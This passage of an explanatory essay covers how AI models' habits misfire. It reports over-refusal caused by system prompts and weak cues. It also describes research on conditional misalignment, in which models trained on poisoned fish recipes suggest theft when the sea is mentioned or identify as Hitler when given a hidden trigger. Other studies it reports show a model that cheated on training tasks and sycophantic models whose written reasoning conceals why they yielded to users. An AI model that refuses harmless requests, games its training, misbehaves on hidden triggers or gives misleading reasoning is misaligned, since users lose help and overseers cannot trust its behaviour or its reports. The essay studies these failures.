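The figures for harmful requests come from deliberately strict grading. For instance, many of the responses Anthropic counted as failures discouraged drug use but still included practical details.

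For every model, the system prompt reduced help with harmful requests and increased refusals of harmless ones. With Fable 5.1, it prevented 486 harmful answers per 10,000 harmful requests and caused 34 needless refusals per 10,000 harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what share of sensitive requests are harmful. If the share is one in 1,000, the prompt is an improvement only if a harmful answer is at least 70 times as bad as a needless refusal. If it is one in ten, the prompt is an improvement even if the two are equally bad.

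Comparing different models is more encouraging. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models, many of them a few years old. The share of harmless requests that a model refused ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often it complied with harmful ones. Airavata, which refused 40.70% of harmless requests, still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.80% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones.

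These results are compatible. If a habit of refusing responds to a crude cue, making the habit more or less sensitive reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better cue can reduce both. Airavata's cue was apparently poor and Qwen's much better, but the Claude.ai prompt seems mainly to have made an existing habit more sensitive. The differences between models come from their whole training, so comparing them doesn't show that a developer could give Airavata a better cue without changing anything else.

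Testers can also miss a bad cue if they look only at a model's average refusal rate. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its rate for harmless prompts overall. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to answer someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

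Some refusals come from a separate filter rather than from a habit the model learned. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because they were stopping too many harmless requests. Those blocks came from such a filter, which Anthropic can adjust without retraining the model. A user may not notice the difference, but someone studying the model's own habits has to switch these filters off first, as Anthropic did for the results in the table.

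### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent trials and sees no misfires. If the heuristic misfires at a rate p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^300

At p = 1%, this chance is about 4.9%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but can't rule out rates just below that. A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 misfires in a million uses.

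As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n clean trials is about 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 clean trials to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 and about 3 million to rule out 1 in a million. Owain Evans, director of the research group Truthful AI, said on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in mid-2026 that even a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious misbehaviour could harm many people if a billion use a chatbot each month.

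The calculation applies separately to each kind of situation. To show that an urge to agree fires in no more than 5% of conversations with a grave mistake, a tester needs 59 trials with grave mistakes in which it never fires. Trials with mistakes about film dates don't count towards the 59. A limit on grave cases therefore takes fairly few trials to check, as long as the tester knows which cases are grave.

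The trials also have to be independent. If a tester rewords the same question 300 times, the answers may all be right or wrong together, and the trials may provide little more evidence than a single one. Most importantly, the limit holds only for situations like those in the trials, so a million clean trials that never mention fish can't show what happens when someone mentions fish.

### Models that misbehave when someone mentions the sea

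In 2025, Evans and colleagues trained chatbots to write code with security flaws without telling the user, and the chatbots also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this spread of bad behaviour beyond a narrow area "emergent misalignment". Others then proposed repairs, such as mixing the bad training examples with many good ones. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several of these repairs.

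In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every recipe with fish or seafood contained something dangerous, such as oleander leaves on baked cod, and all the others were safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples. The researchers then asked the models eight questions unrelated to cooking, such as how to make a quick buck. Each question had an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea, and they collected 100 answers to each.

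The table shows how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to three of the eight questions, after training in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous.

| Question | Ordinary version | Version about fish or the sea |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% |
| Which historical figures to invite to dinner | 0% | 1.4% |
| What to do about boredom | 0% | 8.7% |

In Evans's example from the podcast, the model gave sensible advice about earning money quickly, such as freelancing, but it suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question was about the maritime industry.

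GPT-4.1's behavior differed less clearly between the two kinds of question. The paper's appendix shows it giving misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous, although the main text reports no such answers at any proportion. Ordinary tests might therefore have caught that model.

In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When the researchers used a system prompt to request answers formatted as Python text, the rate was 25%. The request is harmless, but it resembles the training examples.

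Training on the bad examples first and then on 10,000 good conversations worked much better. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when prompts included the same formatting request, and almost never without it. At that rate, a million such requests would still produce 4,100 misaligned answers.

The cue can also be very hard to guess. Training GPT-4.1 on ninety harmless-looking facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer, made it sometimes identify as Hitler when a question came in the format used in training. The researchers tried to prevent this by including the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. After training, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave Hitler's name without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character, so the cue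 was apparently some of the instruction's words, regardless of their meaning.

All these experiments used small amounts of deliberately bad data, and none used reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic study by Anthropic, in which a model learned to cheat on its training tasks and became misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

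A developer who knows what was in the training data can use that knowledge to choose test cues they would otherwise be unlikely to think of, such as fish. If all the graders' examples of correct users were about chemistry, the developer can test other subjects. If a batch of bad examples came from one supplier, the developer can imitate that supplier's formatting.

### Can written reasoning reveal the trigger?

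Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so a tester might try to find the cue by reading it. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how reasoning affects sycophancy in six older models. The models answered multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with an added remark such as "I think the answer is B", where B was wrong. They answered either directly or after reasoning step by step.

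The table gives the share of questions on which a model that had first been right switched to the user's wrong answer.

| Model | Answered directly | Reasoned first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 | 8% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% |

Reasoning helped every model except Claude 3.5, which yielded about twice as often with it. For some models, the improvement is also smaller than it looks, because a model can avoid the user's answer without keeping the right one. Across all the questions, Llama-3.1 chose a third option, neither its original answer nor the user's, 4% of the time without reasoning and 31% with it. Feng and colleagues interpret this as independent thought, but if the original answer was right, the third option is also wrong.

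When the models did give in, their reasoning often hid the cause. On questions with a correct answer, they most often argued for another option, or for none, and then abruptly chose the user's. Less often, they made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the user's answer. On questions of opinion, they tended to list only the advantages of the option the user preferred. A reader who saw only this reasoning might blame bad arithmetic or a one-sided argument rather than the user's remark.

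When a user added a remark such as "I think the answer is B", the model usually didn't mention it or examine the suggested answer more closely than before, even when its reasoning led it to a different answer. Reading the reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for changing the cue. If a calculation error disappears when the tester deletes the remark, the error came from the remark, not from poor arithmetic.

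### Can developers narrow a trigger without side effects?

Retraining a heuristic that fires in the wrong situations may affect more than that heuristic. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave and why, similarly warns that training a model to follow a narrow rule even in cases where the rule doesn't fit may teach the model something broader about itself.

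The constitution gives the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional. A model trained to follow this rule even when the user needs something else might learn that it is the kind of assistant that cares more about protecting itself than about helping the user. A badly chosen trigger could therefore also harm the model's answers on unrelated subjects, such as tax or software.

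Emergent misalignment is the clearest evidence that training can spread like this. Evans's leading explanation is that a chatbot plays a character, the assistant, and that training on bad code changes that character. An assistant that was malicious about Python but kind about everything else would be a very strange character, so a generally malicious one fits the training examples more naturally. When OpenAI repeated the experiment, the model's written reasoning sometimes included statements that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

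A comparison from the original insecure-code study supports the constitution's argument more directly. The researchers trained some models on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. These models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The code was identical, so the difference must have come from what writing it implied about the assistant. However, a legitimate purpose didn't completely prevent misalignment from spreading. When Dubiński and colleagues worded their questions like the training requests, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time.

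Less dramatic training also has side effects. Models that learned to hold firm against mistaken users often became worse at accepting good evidence. But this could happen without any change in character, and adding examples of justified changes of mind often prevented most of the decline.

There is also evidence that training can stay narrow. After training on the poisonous recipes, GPT-4o misbehaved when someone mentioned the sea but answered the ordinary questions normally. Its misbehaviour spread from poisoning a meal to recommending theft, but the situations that triggered it spread much less. Evans also accepts that neural networks can learn very specific behaviours, and says nobody fully understands why the spread occurs.

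The evidence for spread comes mostly from training on lies, poison and sabotaged code, which are much worse than an overcautious suggestion to see a therapist. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that instructions excusing bad behaviour during training work less well when the model already associates that behaviour with bad character. If spread depends on the same association, an overcautious rule should cause less of it. The constitution's warning is therefore plausible, but the experiments don't show how large the effect would be for the kind of rule it describes. Spread could also be useful. Evans expects that training a misaligned model to behave ethically in one narrow area would improve its behaviour elsewhere.

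The formula for judging a single heuristic holds the rest of the system fixed, but retraining does not. A developer can therefore correctly conclude that an urge to agree is misaligned and still make the assistant worse by trying to fix it. In the invented example of 1,000 conversations, replacing the indiscriminate urge with the narrower one gained 1,180 points. If the same training also caused 59 answers as harmful as endorsing a grave mistake, at −20 points each, they would cancel that gain.

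The verdict on the heuristic would still be right, but it wouldn't justify the retraining. To decide whether the retraining was worthwhile, the developer has to compare the whole assistant before and after, including on subjects the training didn't cover and in conversations that resemble the training examples. Other remedies have side effects too. A system prompt can make a model refuse harmless requests, and ablation may disable other functions of the same part of the network. A separate filter doesn't affect the model's other habits, but the faulty habit remains for anyone who uses the model without the filter.
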